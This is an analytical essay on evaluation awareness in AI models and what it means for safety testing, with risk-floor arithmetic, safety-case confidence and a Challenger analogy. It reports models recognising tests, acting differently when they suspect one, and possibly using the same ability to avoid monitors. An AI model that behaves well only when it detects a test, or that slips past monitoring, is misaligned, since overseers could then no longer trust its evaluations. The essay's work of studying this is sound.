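Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of the two a transcript came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model in each company's line did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when judging its own transcripts, labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every kind of traditional test, but only about 5% of those from real conversations.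 The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

A model's output doesn't reliably show whether it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could use the internal activity of all six models they studied to tell tests from ordinary conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint of suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests as significant and "not always verbalized".

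Evaluators have already lost some evidence because models recognised that they were being tested. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model opportunities for blackmail and murder, but it remarked so often that it was in a test that the company did not trust the results to represent its real behaviour. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

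It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misaligned actions became more likely in some cases. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If a model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes and those rates held, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%, a difference hardly worth correcting. *SayDo* also found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model poured a liquid after reasoning that refusing was probably the right answer but that the test required it to pour.

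The effect would be far larger for a model that recognised nearly all tests and behaved well whenever it did. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 real uses but recognises 99% of tests. It then fails only once in 100,000 tests and has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, compared with 5% for a model with the same failure rate that can't recognise tests. So 3,000 clean tests would be almost no evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, though they would be strong evidence under the zero-failure formula. The company would need about 300,000 clean tests to get evidence that strong, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

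### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

A probabilistic risk assessment would split the board's question into events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, a 20% chance that tests miss this, a 10% chance that monitoring fails to catch what the model then does, and a 50% chance that people can't reverse the harm. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 risk of irreversible harm. But the ability that let the model pass the tests might also help it avoid the monitors. If that raises the chance of monitoring failure to 50%, the risk is 1 in 200.

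An engineer can find a battery's failure rate by counting dead batteries. The company could measure how often its monitors catch misbehaviour that its staff have planted, but it has no comparable record of misaligned models to base the 10% on. It can still use the arithmetic to find which safeguard matters most, as engineers did for the Shuttle.

Anthropic has published arguments with this kind of structure, but they conclude with verbal ratings instead of probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 report also rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disagreed with the reasoning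 behind the February rating. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. A board can see from the new rating which way the risk has moved, but it can't compare "low" with a numerical limit such as NASA's 1 in 270.

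Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in this kind of argument. They took a safety case for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it cannot help attackers, and calculated how much confidence in each part would justify 95% confidence in the whole.

For a safety case fragment with seven parts, the company would need 99.3% confidence in each part to have about 95% confidence in the whole. One method multiplies the seven confidences, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The other adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%. If the company could justify only 95% confidence in each part, its confidence in the whole would be 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3% would be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future,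 and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a less subjective way to produce the inputs. They used a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise, but replaced the experts with language models. This makes the exercise easier for outsiders to repeat, which is an advantage when a company is judging its own product. However, models trained on similar text may give similar estimates that are all wrong.

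Separate arguments for the same conclusion could justify more confidence than one alone. If two independent arguments each deserve 90% confidence, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both rely on the same tests, and the company is 90% confident that those tests represent real use, together they can't justify more than 90% confidence.

However, the model may be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 10% doubt about the argument does not imply a 10% chance of disaster. To estimate the chance of disaster, the board also needs to know how likely disaster would be if the argument were wrong.

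### A floor that more tests cannot lower

Let c be the company's credence, after testing, that the tests represent real use. Let t be the failure probability if they do and q the failure probability if they don't. The overall failure probability is

p = c · t + (1 − c) · q

More clean tests reduce t but don't change q. If c is 90% and q is 30%, the second term is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, and p can't fall below that however many tests the model passes. The table assumes that each test is a full trial of the deployment and uses a uniform prior for t, so t is 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests.

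| Clean tests | t | Overall p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 3.0% |

The first hundred tests are highly informative, but the last 999,000 add almost nothing. An estimate based only on t would put the risk at one in a million, 30,000 times lower than the company's own beliefs imply.

The floor depends equally on the two judgements behind it:

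| Credence that tests represent use | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

With q at 30%, each percentage point of doubt about whether the tests represent actual use adds 0.3 percentage points to the floor. To get the floor below 1 in 270, the company would need to be almost 99% sure that they do. Halving q, perhaps by limiting what the model can access, lowers the floor as much as halving the doubt.

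A perfect test record can even raise the floor. Suppose the company is initially 90% sure that its tests are representative. It gives the model an 80% chance of passing them all if they are, and a 100% chance if they aren't, because the model would recognise them as tests. After a clean pass, the company's credence that the tests are representative falls from 90% to 0.72/0.82, or 88%, and the floor rises from 3% to 3.7%. Salako and Zhao found the same effect in their worst-case analysis, where a very long clean record eventually made a system look less reliable.

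Evidence about the tests themselves lowers the doubt. Williams and colleagues tried to simulate the work that OpenAI's staff do with coding agents, including the replies from the agents' software tools. When the simulator had the original code, past tool results and other context, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that information, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This is a good reason to raise c for routine coding, but a much weaker reason to raise it for a situation where the model could take control, since no past session contains one.

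The 3% is a lower bound on what someone with these beliefs should expect. It is not a measurement, and someone else could reasonably start from a different row of the table.

### Whether rough numbers help

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues for using such estimates anyway, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the Challenger accident. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned managers about the seals six months before the accident. The night before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol at first agreed, but reversed its position after a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?"

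Price considers the objection that Challenger's engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't, and replies that the difference is only one of degree. Nobody had run large trials of cold O-rings either, and risk managers constantly have to work with imprecise, disputed numbers drawn from expert judgement. Waiting for better numbers also has consequences. Another objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a terrible outcome with a tiny probability. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

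Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With q at 30%, a company could meet this limit only if its doubt about its tests were below 1 in 3 million. Even with no doubt about them, it would need about 30 million trials without a failure for 95% confidence. Nobody could show this by testing, so the limit in effect requires either a different kind of evidence or no deployment.

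The Challenger disaster supports listening to engineers more than it supports trusting numbers. The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure was also rough, and it misled people because it looked like the result of an analysis. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was far better, but in hindsight the risk appeared nearer 1 in 10. Boisjoly's group also knew the part in question and had a specific reason to fear the cold. Price acknowledges that AI researchers are less directly connected to a machine that nobody has built, and leading researchers disagree about the danger.

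Rough numbers are harder to defend when the person choosing them wants a particular answer. A company could move from the second row of the table above to the last by declaring itself 99.9% sure of its tests, and nobody could prove it wrong before the deployment. OpenAI's forecasters had no obvious reason to prefer the wrong answer, and they were still off by a factor of 21 on a behaviour they could count. An estimate of something nobody has seen could easily be further off, and a board that received "3%" without the reasoning might treat it like a measured failure rate.

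Publishing the inputs along with the result helps assessors find the source of a disagreement. Suppose one assessor puts c, the probability that the tests are right, at 90% and q, the probability of failure if they are wrong, at 30%, while another gives 99.9% and 1%. Their floors on the probability of failure, (1 − c)q, are 3% and 0.001%, which differ by a factor of 3,000. A factor of 100 comes from their doubts about the tests, and a factor of 30 from what they expect if the tests are wrong. Reporting only "low" or "very low" would have hidden this. They could narrow the larger disagreement by finding out how often the model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently.
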